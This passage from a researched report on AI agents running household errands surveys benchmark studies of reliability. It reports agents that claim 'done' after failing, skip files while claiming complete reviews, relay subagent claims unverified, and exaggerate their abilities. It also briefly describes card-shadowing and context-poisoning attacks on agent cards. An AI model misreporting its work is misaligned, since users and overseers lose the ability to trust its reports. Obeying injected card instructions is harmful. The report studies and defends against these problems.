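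The researchers ran each task several times and introduced a measure called pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For an agent that succeeded 6 times out of 8, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. An older measure from research on code generation, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@2 is 27/28, or about 0.96. pass@k suits code generation because a programmer can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests, but an assistant buying a pump can't place several orders and keep only one that succeeds.

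On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, so it must have done some tasks almost every time and others rarely. When a task fails, asking the same agent again helps the assistant if the failure was bad luck, but not if the agent nearly always fails at that task.

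GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones do better, but they still succeed less often three times in a row than on a single attempt. On the leaderboard of CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.67 on single attempts and 0.58 on three successes in a row. GPT-5.2 scores slightly higher on the first measure (0.68) and lower on the second (0.53), so the better choice depends on the errand. The single-attempt score matters for someone buying one drain pump, while someone whose assistant reorders the same groceries every week should care more about repeated success.

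*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that consistency has also improved more slowly than accuracy. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36. Scores stayed low even for the most recent models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers warn that they may have overestimated consistency in normal use, because they turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it.

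The researchers also reworded the requests. Some models that handled a broken connection or an odd date format well did worse when a request like "cancel my subscription" became "end my plan". In an errand, the coordinating assistant chooses the words, so two users with different assistants could get different results from the same repair firm's agent. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in the customer-service tasks. The study covered 26 customer-service tasks and 165 general ones, a narrow basis for claims about errands in general.

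### How often agents report failures as successes

None of these measures shows what an agent reports after it fails. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied this in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The runs came from a public leaderboard and covered eight model families, mostly from about late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs, or 82%, according to the benchmark's check of the final state.

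Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by the agent's last message. Messages with phrases such as "has been processed" or "you're all set" counted as claims of success, and those with phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" counted as admissions of failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
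|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs. (Advani's text rounds the retail figure to 48%.) About one in ten of all airline and retail runs were false successes.

Models differed even more than these domains did. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in 30 to 35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model had the highest rate even though it writes out long reasoning before it answers. In the failed runs that Advani inspected, it used that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked, then told the customer that it had worked.

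Matching phrases is a crude way to classify messages, but a human check of 200 failures agreed with the labels in 91.5% of cases. The benchmark's own grading may be a bigger problem. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. They point out that a wrong answer key makes an agent that solved the task look overconfident. If some of those errors survive in τ²-bench, a few of Advani's false successes were real successes.

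An agent can also leave the database correct while breaking the rules, for example by issuing a return without asking the customer first. Advani cites research by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that τ-bench counts as successes.

### Why the telecom figure is only suggestive

The 3% in telecom seems to suggest a remedy for false success. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls its airline and retail tasks single-control because only the agent can look at or change the database, and the simulated customer knows only what the agent writes. The telecom tasks are dual-control, meaning both can act. The agent has the phone company's customer records, and the customer has a simulated phone, with tools to check the status bar, restart it or turn off airplane mode. The agent has to diagnose the fault by telling the customer what to try.

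A plausible explanation is that a customer who can look at the phone can reply that there is still no signal, which makes it harder for the agent to end the conversation with a false claim. The dishwasher errand has both kinds of setting. The pump order is single-control, because only the retailer can see its database. The repair is closer to dual-control, because the user can run the dishwasher and see whether it drains.

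The comparison can't establish the cause, however, because telecom is the only dual-control domain and differs from the others in other ways. Telecom tasks involve fixing a connection, while airline and retail tasks mostly involve changing records, and the agents follow different policies. Some of the phrases Advani searched for, such as a refund of a stated amount, fit retail and airline tasks better than telecom tasks. The 3% figure is also based on only 15 false successes. Advani therefore treats the effect of a second observer as a hypothesis that needs testing in more dual-control settings.

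### A replication with personal apps

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents carry out a user's requests in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agents set a status field to "success" or "fail", so nobody has to interpret a closing message to tell whether they claimed success. Separate tests check what changed in the apps. Among 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agents had reported success in 1,425 (75.8%). The models date from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the rate may not hold for current models.

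The figure also covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two always set the status to "success" when they finished, whatever had happened, much as the sample A2A server sends "Done!" without checking the reply.

False success was more common on easy tasks (88%) than on hard ones (70%), and more common in the music app (94.5%) than in the shopping app (65%). Advani suggests that a failure is harder to hide when a task requires an order or a payment.

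### Asking another model to judge

Companies often use one language model to judge the work of another. Advani tested five judges on 295 of the customer-service runs and measured each judge's AUROC. This is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

The highest score for any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, so they rated agents that reported failure as more suspect than agents that falsely reported success. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only the sequence of actions and had to separate false successes from honest failures, the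 best score was 0.54.

These judges could read the database calls and their results. A coordinating assistant sees only the business agent's messages, so it has less evidence to go on. But the judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may be better.

Advani got better results with a much simpler program, a classifier trained on the words and word pairs in known false and real successes. It scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training, and 0.95 on AppWorld, where it used sequences of actions instead of words. If a company's staff could review one run in ten, the classifier would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

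Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, so a reviewer can use it to choose which runs to check but not to determine whether an order exists. It also depends on the vocabulary of one trade. A classifier trained on airlines and applied to retail, or the reverse, scored about 0.69, and it needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain to recover. In a small test, rewriting honest admissions in a confident style caused it to misclassify them a fifth of the time.

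Another weakness in the comparison is that Advani selected the false successes for their confident wording but did not select the real successes this way, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise confident wording. Advani's checks reduce this worry. Hiding the 30 most telling words and phrases barely changed the result, and a version without access to the closing message did nearly as well. Still, an assistant that receives the message "your order is confirmed" needs to separate true confirmations from false ones, which is a harder test than the one the classifier passed.

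### How far to believe "done"

An assistant that receives a report of "done" should account for the chance that it is false. Suppose an agent succeeds 85% of the time, close to the average in Advani's runs, and always reports its successes. If it reports a share f of its failures as successes, the chance that "done" is true is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15f). The table sets f to the lowest and highest rates among Advani's models and to the airline rate.

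| Failures reported as successes | True "done" in 1,000 tasks | False "done" in 1,000 tasks | Chance that "done" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 850 | about 20 | 0.98 |
| 45% | 850 | about 68 | 0.93 |
| 79% | 850 | about 119 | 0.88 |

An errand combines several reports, so even 0.88 may not be good enough. If the retailer's agent and the repair firm's agent both report "done" and each report has a 0.93 chance of being true, the chance that both are true is about 0.86, assuming independence. Reports of "done" are less reliable on harder tasks. If an agent succeeds 51% of the time, like the best model on the banking test, and reports 45% of its failures as successes, only 70% of its "done" reports would be true.

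A less capable agent can be the better choice. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and reports 13% of its failures as successes, its reports of success are true 95% of the time. That makes it better than the agent that succeeds 85% of the time but reports most of its failures as successes, at least for a user who can find another firm when told that an errand failed.

An honest report of failure is useful because the assistant can act on it. Suppose the assistant turns to an equally good alternative whenever it learns that the scheduling agent with the 80% success rate has failed. If it learns of every failure, the step succeeds 96% of the time. If 45% of the failures are reported as "done", the step succeeds 89% of the time, and if 79% are, it succeeds 83% of the time, only slightly more often than with no alternative. For the pump, an honest report of failure means the assistant has to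 search again, while a false "done" can cost the user the $60 call-out fee.

### When a business changes the model

All these estimates depend on the assistant knowing how the agent behaves, but a business can replace the agent's model or instructions without telling anyone. The address and the agent card may stay the same. If the new model succeeds just as often but reports 79% of its failures as successes, up from 13% with the old model, the chance that "done" is true falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The assistant can't detect this change from any single message.

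The assistant would be slow to notice the change from experience. Even if it checked every result, there would be about a 50% chance that five "done" reports in a row from the new agent were all true.

An average can also hide a change that matters to one user. An update could make a firm's agent better at booking visits and worse at cancelling them without changing the average. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that pass^k doesn't show how reliability changes on individual tasks, so the paper compares repeated runs of the same task before and after a change. Rabanser and colleagues also call for retesting agents over time, since reliability can degrade unnoticed as the systems around an agent change. A business could run these tests on its own agent, but an outside assistant would have to place and cancel test orders, which most shops would presumably not welcome.

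### Newer models and other kinds of work

Most of the evidence on models released since Advani's runs comes from programming and document work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve models tested in September, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The researchers asked each agent to review a set of files, then checked its log to see which files it had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had read a single distinctive line of it.

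The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete reviews. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. Across models, the rate of misleading reports in incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

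These figures can't replace Advani's 45% in the calculation above, because Smyth and colleagues checked whether the agent did the work it described, while Advani checked whether the outcome existed. Smyth and colleagues also used long, demanding reviews because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent tasks. An agent that places one order has less tedious work to skip. Still, the results make it hard to argue that newer models no longer have the problem. They also suggest that truthfulness isn't consistent across a company's models, since GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of false success in Advani's runs, while the GPT-5.6 models were misleading about 94% of the reviews they left incomplete.

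In one experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to hand off parts of the review to sub-agents. The agents covered more files, but 83 to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. The paper quotes Anthropic's documentation, in which the company acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A coordinating assistant that did this would pass on a retailer's false report of success to the user as its own.

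The reason models do this is unsettled. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, because the grader, human or automated, often can't tell whether the agent did the work. They note that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after that change. A business's agent may also make false claims because they help the business, as sellers' agents did in BazaarBench, but agents can falsely report success without that motive.

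In everyday programming the problem is less extreme but still common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had given real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The agents had usually done some real work. One passed 225 tests but sent its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, based on a check of the old version.

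Errands could fail in similar ways. A retailer's agent could place a real order but send it to an old address, or give a valid tracking number that belongs to last month's parcel. Yang and colleagues studied sessions that developers chose to publish, so the 37% figure may not hold even for other programmers. A work report with dozens of claims also has more room for error than a booking confirmation.

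Their study also suggests that judges have improved, at least when they can compare an agent's report with a log of everything it did. With that log, GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them. When it also had a checklist of typical errors, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A customer's assistant can't check reports against such a log.

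The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested agents on tasks closer to errands. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), three unnamed models were given twelve office and customer tasks, such as checking a delayed order, processing a refund and booking a flight. Depending on the model and the test setup, 35% to 75% of runs met every criterion for correctness. Reviewers also found mismatches between what agents claimed and what they had done. The study was mainly about leaks of private data, so it is better evidence that such mismatches occur in errands than of how often they occur.

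The instructions that a business gives its agent may matter as much as its choice of model. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, gave agents tasks that they couldn't complete as asked because a file was missing or a tool didn't work. Qwen3-8B falsely reported success in 81% of runs when urged not to give up, 74% with a neutral prompt, and 33% when asked to report its limitations. For Gemma3-12B, the rates were 58%, 58% and 38%. Both models are small and much less capable than the ones large companies use, and every task was designed to fail, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. But a shop that tells its agent to resolve every request without involving staff is using something like the first prompt, and the customer's assistant doesn't see that instruction.

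## Trust: identity, claimed ability and reputation

An assistant that can't see a business agent's model or instructions still has to decide whether to give it a job. Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that another agent can carry out a task within its stated limits and in line with what the delegator meant. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of how reliable that agent has been. Every assistant can read the same reputation, but each forms its own level of trust in the agent for a particular task. The same record may be enough for a $120 pump repair but not for leaving the firm a house key for a week.

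The DeepMind paper also uses "trust" for the threshold that a delegator sets before handing over a task. This threshold is worth distinguishing from the estimate because it depends on how much a failure would harm the user, not on evidence about the agent.

The assistant has to find out whether the other agent really represents the business it names, whether it can do the task, and whether it has done such tasks well before. A verified name is no evidence of skill, and a firm's good record doesn't help a user who is dealing with an impostor.

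### What a signed agent card proves

Suppose a repair firm, Harbor Appliance, publishes a signed agent card, following the steps in Google's A2A specification. The firm's software first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that two copies of the same card match character for character. It signs that text with a private key, which only the firm should hold. It then attaches the signature, an identifier for the key and, optionally, a web address where others can find the matching public key.

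The user's assistant fetches the card, sets the signature aside, puts the rest into the same standard form and obtains the public key. It can then use the key to check whether the signature matches the text. If anyone has altered the card, for instance by changing the address for sending tasks, the check fails.

A successful test shows that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this card. That helps against shadowing, an attack Ghumare takes from work by the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. The test helps only if the assistant gets the public key from a place the attacker doesn't control. Otherwise the attacker can sign the copied card with a new key, point to the matching public key, and pass the test.

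The assistant can store the keys of firms it already knows. For a new firm, it can fetch the card and the key from the firm's web domain and check the domain's TLS certificate, as a browser does for a secure page. This ties the card to a domain name, but the assistant still needs some reason to believe that the domain belongs to the Harbor Appliance the user meant and not to a firm with a similar name.

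The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification", which overstates what they do. Ghumare's guide, which the foundation published two weeks later, explains more carefully that a signature protects the integrity of the card, and that the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

The specification also makes signing optional and only recommends that clients check a signature before trusting a card. AG2's *Card Signing*, a documentation page for a software framework for building agents, describes signing and checking as independent settings, and developers have to turn on each one. A retailer gains nothing from signing its card if the assistant never checks the signature.

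A card with a valid signature can still be unsafe to read. Ghumare describes context poisoning, in which a card's descriptions or sample requests contain instructions aimed at the model that reads them. The owner of a valid key can also write such instructions, so Ghumare advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input.

Trust is hard to judge when a properly signed agent represents an incompetent firm. Harbor Appliance is a real business, its key is safe, and its agent books the right visits, but its technicians replace pumps when the fault is a blocked hose. Every identity check succeeds, and the card correctly lists dishwasher repairs among the firm's services.

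Harbor's agent handles bookings well, but its technicians do poor repairs, so a test of the agent alone would overrate the firm. The identity check is still useful because it gives the user a business to complain to and lets the assistant record the failed repair against the right firm. It can't show whether a competent firm's agent will put the firm's interests ahead of the user's.

### When agents grade themselves

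The easiest evidence of ability to get is an agent's own claim. Prakash tested what happens when a router, the software that assigns tasks to agents, relies on such claims. He simulated ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 1. Seven reported their quality accurately to within 0.02. The other three exaggerated by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to make their claims the highest of the ten. The router assigned 100 tasks under each of three rules, and the quality of each result was the agent's true quality plus a little random noise.

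| How the router chose | Average quality of results | Tasks given to exaggerating agents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest self-claimed quality | 0.55 | 100% |
| Highest attested quality | 0.95 | 0% |

Selecting agents by their self-claimed quality did worse than chance because it favored exaggeration. An agent with a true quality of 0.55 that claims 0.97 always ranks above an honest agent with a true quality of 0.95.

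The result for attested quality is an upper limit, because "attested" in the simulation meant that the router knew each agent's true quality, which no outside tester does. Self-claims did worse than chance in only 10 of the 36 configurations Prakash tested, which varied the share of dishonest agents, the size of their exaggerations and the number of agents. In most of those 10, at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. With fewer or smaller exaggerations, self-claims could still beat random choice, though they never matched attested quality.

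Prakash also ran ten reasoning tasks on real models: Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a version of Haiku told to answer in one or two sentences. This restricted version had the highest self-claimed quality. Sonnet graded the answers from 1 to 10. The grades averaged 8.90 when models were chosen by self-claimed quality, and 9.30 when they were chosen either by attested quality or at random. This is weak support for the simulation, because there were only ten tasks, Sonnet graded some of its own answers, and choosing by attested quality did no better than choosing at random.

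For errands, the simulation is most useful as a warning that businesses have an incentive to exaggerate. A2A cards have no standard quality score, but an assistant that compares skill descriptions faces much the same problem when every repair firm calls itself an expert. Since these firms all want orders, more than 30% of them may well exaggerate.

Prakash proposes labelling each quality claim with its source. The source may be the agent itself, routing software that observed the quality in past calls, a named issuer that vouched for it, or an outside service that measured it on a standard set of tasks. An assistant could then ignore claims that agents make about themselves. An agent that invents a score can also invent a label, so the labels would need protection too. Prakash acknowledges that he has not built the system of issuers, signatures and expiry dates that this would require.

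### Where outside evidence comes from

The assistant's own experience is the hardest evidence for a business to fake, but it is scarce for jobs as rare as a dishwasher repair. If users agreed to share their results, a company with millions of users could pool them and learn about Harbor Appliance from hundreds of visits. The assistant should count only outcomes that it or the user has confirmed. Otherwise, false reports of "done" will improve the agent's record.

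Third-party tests solve the problem of scarcity, because a tester can send the same 200 practice bookings to every firm's agent and publish comparable scores. But Prakash warns that the scores become outdated when a business updates its model. The same problem affects older ways of calculating reputation. *EigenTrust*, a well-known method for file-sharing networks, combines users' experiences of one another into an overall score. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), such methods assume fairly stable identities and don't directly deal with an agent whose code someone has replaced.

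Certificates can be more specific than a score. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent carry a portfolio of signed credentials, each covering one kind of work. The delegator would check a finished task and issue a signed receipt naming the task, date and specification. An assistant looking for someone to replace a pump could ask for receipts from earlier pump replacements. A signature proves who issued a receipt, but it doesn't prove the work was good. A careless customer can sign for a bad repair, and a dishonest firm can create fake customers to sign its receipts.

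Public ratings cover more businesses than the other sources but are the easiest to corrupt. Firms can buy or write favourable reviews. Tomašev and colleagues also describe reputation sabotage, in which a competitor orders real work and falsely reports that it failed.

Even honest ratings can mislead when agents choose their jobs. The same researchers point out that an agent can raise its score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose one firm takes every job and succeeds at 98% of its 60 easy jobs and 75% of its 40 hard ones, or 88.8% overall. Another accepts only easy jobs and succeeds at 95% of them. The second firm has the higher overall rate, although the first is better at easy jobs and is the only one with a record on hard ones. To compare them fairly, an assistant needs to know what kind of job each customer ordered and which requests each firm turned down.

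### Updating an estimate from a few errands

An assistant with little to go on but its own experience can use a standard statistical method that treats its starting assumption as a handful of past errands. For example, an assumption that a typical repair firm succeeds 80% of the time could count as four successes and one failure. After s successes in n confirmed errands, the estimated chance of success is then (4 + s) / (5 + n).

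| Confirmed record | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No errands | 4 / 5 | 0.80 |
| One success | 5 / 6 | 0.83 |
| One failure | 4 / 6 | 0.67 |
| Two successes, one failure | 6 / 8 | 0.75 |
| Three successes | 7 / 8 | 0.88 |
| 192 successes in 200 | 196 / 205 | 0.96 |

One failure moves the estimate much further than one success, because the assistant expected success. A firm with a perfect record over three errands also ranks below one that failed 8 times in 200. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) draws the same distinction between a reputation's level (how favourable it is), which is all a five-star display shows, and its maturity (how much evidence supports it).

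Two users with the same evidence can reasonably choose different firms if a failure would cost them different amounts. Suppose the firm with three successes charges $120, the firm with 200 errands charges $130, and their estimated failure rates differ by about 8 percentage points. If a failed visit costs the user only the $60 call-out fee, the established firm's lower failure rate saves about $5 on average, which is less than the $10 difference in price. If the user also values a wasted morning at $100, it saves about $13, making the established firm the better choice.

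With so few errands, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. An assistant that began at 0.50, with the weight of one success and one failure, would reach only 0.80 after the same three successes. The formula also assumes that the agent hasn't changed. It treats all errands as alike, so the assistant should keep separate counts for easy and hard ones.

If the assistant learns that the firm has replaced its model, it can discount the old record. Counting each of the 200 past errands as a tenth of an errand lowers the estimate only from 0.96 to 0.93, but it makes new results count for more. Two failures in a row would then lower the estimate to 0.86, compared with 0.95 without the discount.

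### Signed outputs and richer identities

A signed card identifies who published an agent's description, but it doesn't cover the messages the agent sends afterwards. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) propose signing those messages too. The company's server software, rather than the model, computes a hash of each message (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) and signs a record containing it. If a retailer's agent writes "your order is confirmed", the user can later prove that the retailer's system released those words. The words may still be false, and the server will sign a message that an attacker has tricked the model into writing.

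Their design also records who handed work to whom. When the repair firm passes a visit to a subcontractor, both companies sign the record of the handoff. In the simpler designs that Liu and Yu compared, only the subcontractor signs, so a thief with the subcontractor's key could claim that the repair firm had sent the job. Requiring both signatures prevents this unless the thief has both keys, but the handoff fails if the repair firm's system is not online to sign.

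Liu and Yu built and tested this, running separate programs on one laptop. One agent found another through its A2A card, and the second agent called a tool and wrote an answer with a small language model. All 30 tasks with jointly signed records passed verification, and the system rejected a handoff claim forged with the second agent's key alone. Tasks with jointly signed records took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 for tasks without any signed records. All 1,000 test records passed verification on three servers in Amazon's cloud. In a separate test, the verifier rejected all 27,000 deliberately corrupted records.

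The software therefore works as designed and adds little delay. But no separate companies took part, and the design relies on a registry that admits only authorised businesses, because an impostor with a registered key would produce valid signatures. Liu and Yu state that the design doesn't protect an open system where attackers can register themselves.

*InterSAGE*, a design by Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), covers more but has less evidence behind it. Its identity card separately binds an agent to its developer, its code, the business that operates it and the setting in which it runs, whereas a TLS certificate ties a key only to a domain name. The supplier of each skill or tool also issues a signed credential for it, which belongs to one agent so that another can't reuse it.

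Such a card could help an assistant notice that a repair firm has replaced its agent's code. The assistant might still miss a change of model, because an agent often calls a model hosted by another company, which can update the model without any change to the agent's code. A credential for a booking tool shows that an agent may use the firm's calendar, but not whether it will pick the right day. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave the proofs and performance tests for later publications.

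### Open reputation or an approved list

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries of agents can grow large enough. They favour decentralised markets in which anyone's agent can bid for a task and the delegator checks its certificates. An open market lets a new repair firm compete on its first day, and no single company decides who may trade. However, the public record in such a market may not be reliable.

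ERC-8004 is the largest attempt so far. It is a standard for registries on public blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and other parties can leave feedback about it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines every registration and piece of feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It looks especially for Sybil behaviour, in which one party operates many identities and presents them as independent.

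| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged for coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a manipulation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

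The registry forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate from there. The scores also aren't comparable, because one reviewer may rate how often an agent is online and another how often it succeeds. The Sybil flags are based on patterns of coordination, so some flagged reviewers may be innocent. Even so, an assistant that chose a repair firm by these scores would mostly be relying on ratings that a few parties had given themselves. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that a buyer's agent that turns such a score directly into a payment decision has no built-in cap on its losses, so any spending limit must be set elsewhere.

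Even with better feedback, an agent with a bad reputation can abandon its identity and start again under a new one. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that can either stay honest and keep its reputation or cheat once and restart under a penalised identity. As a simplified example, suppose a seller's agent earns $200 a week because of its reputation and holds $3,000 in customers' prepayments. If it can rebuild the same trade under a new identity in 4 weeks, disappearing with the money costs it only $800 in lost earnings, so cheating is profitable. If rebuilding takes 26 weeks, it loses $5,200, which is more than it can steal, so it does better by staying honest. A good reputation also brings in larger orders, so it increases both what an agent can steal and what it stands to lose.

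Gatta and colleagues consider requiring a deposit that a cheating agent would forfeit, but this makes honest business more expensive too. A repair firm with a licence, a van and a known address already has something to lose. For such firms, it makes sense to attach reputation to the business, which would keep it whenever it changed agents.

A more promising open system rates providers by payments instead of reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66 million payments for online services, worth $6.1 million, on the x402 payment system. It gives an unfamiliar provider a higher rating if its customers also pay providers the user already pays. An attacker can create any number of fake customers, but they count only to the extent that they spend real money at providers the user already pays.

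In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% under an ordinary method based on similar customers. The best version of the system also ranked each buyer's next new provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by popularity.

These are good results for a market in which the median payment is one cent, but they apply poorly to the dishwasher example. The ratings predict where buyers will spend money, not whether they were satisfied. The system can't rate a firm that has no customers in common with the user's existing providers. The protection also grows with the buyer's own spending, and at 20% of that spending, misleading someone who spends $50 would cost about $10. Circle, whose research group did the work, issues the digital dollar that most of these payments use, so it has an interest in such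 markets.

With a curated list, someone vets each business before its agent can appear. Ramji and colleagues accept that this resists fake identities, but they object that human reviewers can't keep up as the number of services grows, and that everyone comes to depend on one authority's judgement. A curator might also favour businesses that pay it, or leave out small firms that don't have time to apply. A firm may also switch to a different model after passing the review. Xiong and colleagues studied only open registries, so their figures don't show that curated lists do better.

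For household errands, the case for vetting is nevertheless stronger at present. A city has few enough appliance repair firms for people to check them, the jobs cost $100 or more, and the technician enters the user's home. Open ratings are better suited to cheap online services, because a bad choice wastes a cent and the assistant can try another provider within seconds.

The two approaches can also work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends binding every agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. A list could admit any business that proves its legal identity and rely on ratings for quality, with only customers who have paid allowed to rate. A good new firm would still have no ratings. Tomašev and colleagues would give a new agent tighter limits and more oversight at first and relax them as its record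 grows, so the assistant might book a new firm for a filter cleaning before booking it for a $120 repair.

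## Loyalty: whose interests each agent serves

An agent is loyal to someone if it acts for that person even when another party would gain from a different choice. A repair firm's agent works for the firm, so it can work against the user even if the firm has a good record and a properly signed card. Loyalty is different from honesty, since the firm's agent can tell the truth throughout and still try to get the highest price. It is also different from competence, since a more skilled agent working for the firm may cost the user more.

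The principal-agent problem, in which an agent's motives differ from its principal's, is hard to solve because the principal can't observe everything the agent knows or does. Economists call these problems hidden information and hidden action. For example, a dishwasher's owner may not know what fault the technician found (hidden information) or whether the technician looked for a blockage before fitting a new pump (hidden action).

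In the dishwasher errand, the coordinating assistant's principal is the user, and the repair agent's principal is the repair firm, so the user and the repair agent are on opposite sides of a sale. If the agent offers a $120 visit without suggesting that the user clean the filter first, it may be doing what the firm wants. It is less clear whose interests the agent should serve once the user relies on the firm's diagnosis, because the firm is then both seller and adviser and may recommend a repair the machine doesn't need.

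### Bargaining, silence, falsehood and manipulation

After paying $85 for the pump, the user has $135 left. Suppose the repair firm quotes $120 but would accept $105. The assistant offers $100, the firm's agent comes down to $110, and they agree. Neither side revealed its limit or wrote anything false, so this is honest bargaining. *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a buyer with a $100 ceiling and a merchant with a $90 floor settle on $95 for a grinder.

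If both agents were supposed to state their true limits and split the difference, each would gain by misstating its own. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, recounts a theorem Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each privately know what a deal is worth to them, and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, no bargaining procedure can guarantee all of the following: every worthwhile deal happens, both sides do best by being truthful about their values, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider has to pay a subsidy. Ordinary bargaining gives up some truthfulness and loses some good deals. For example, if the assistant refuses to go above $100, the firm may turn down a visit that would have suited both sides at $110.

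In selective disclosure, an agent writes only true statements but leaves out something the user would want to know. The repair firm's agent might offer Wednesday at $120 without mentioning that the same visit costs $95 on Thursday. The best defence is for the user's assistant to ask directly whether a cheaper slot exists. The agent then has to answer, openly decline, or write something false.

The retailer's agent would be making a false statement if it said the pump was in stock and would arrive on Tuesday when the database showed none until the following week. The agent's model may have produced this error by accident, or the retailer may have told it to promise whatever closes the sale. The user loses the $60 call-out fee either way, but a deliberate falsehood is likely to recur whenever it would help make a sale.

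An agent manipulates the other side when it tries to get a decision by interfering with how that side decides, instead of giving it good reasons. The repair firm's agent might falsely claim that the price expires in five minutes, or that a failed pump could flood the kitchen tonight. Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer* describes such false urgency, along with friendly questions about the customer's background that are meant to collect private information.

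The same message to an assistant can fall under several of these headings, depending on facts the message doesn't include. "Only one Wednesday slot is left" is useful information if it is true. If the firm has six slots, the message is false and manipulative. If the firm releases its slots one at a time so that it can always send this message, the message is accurate but misleading.

### Choosing among sellers' agents

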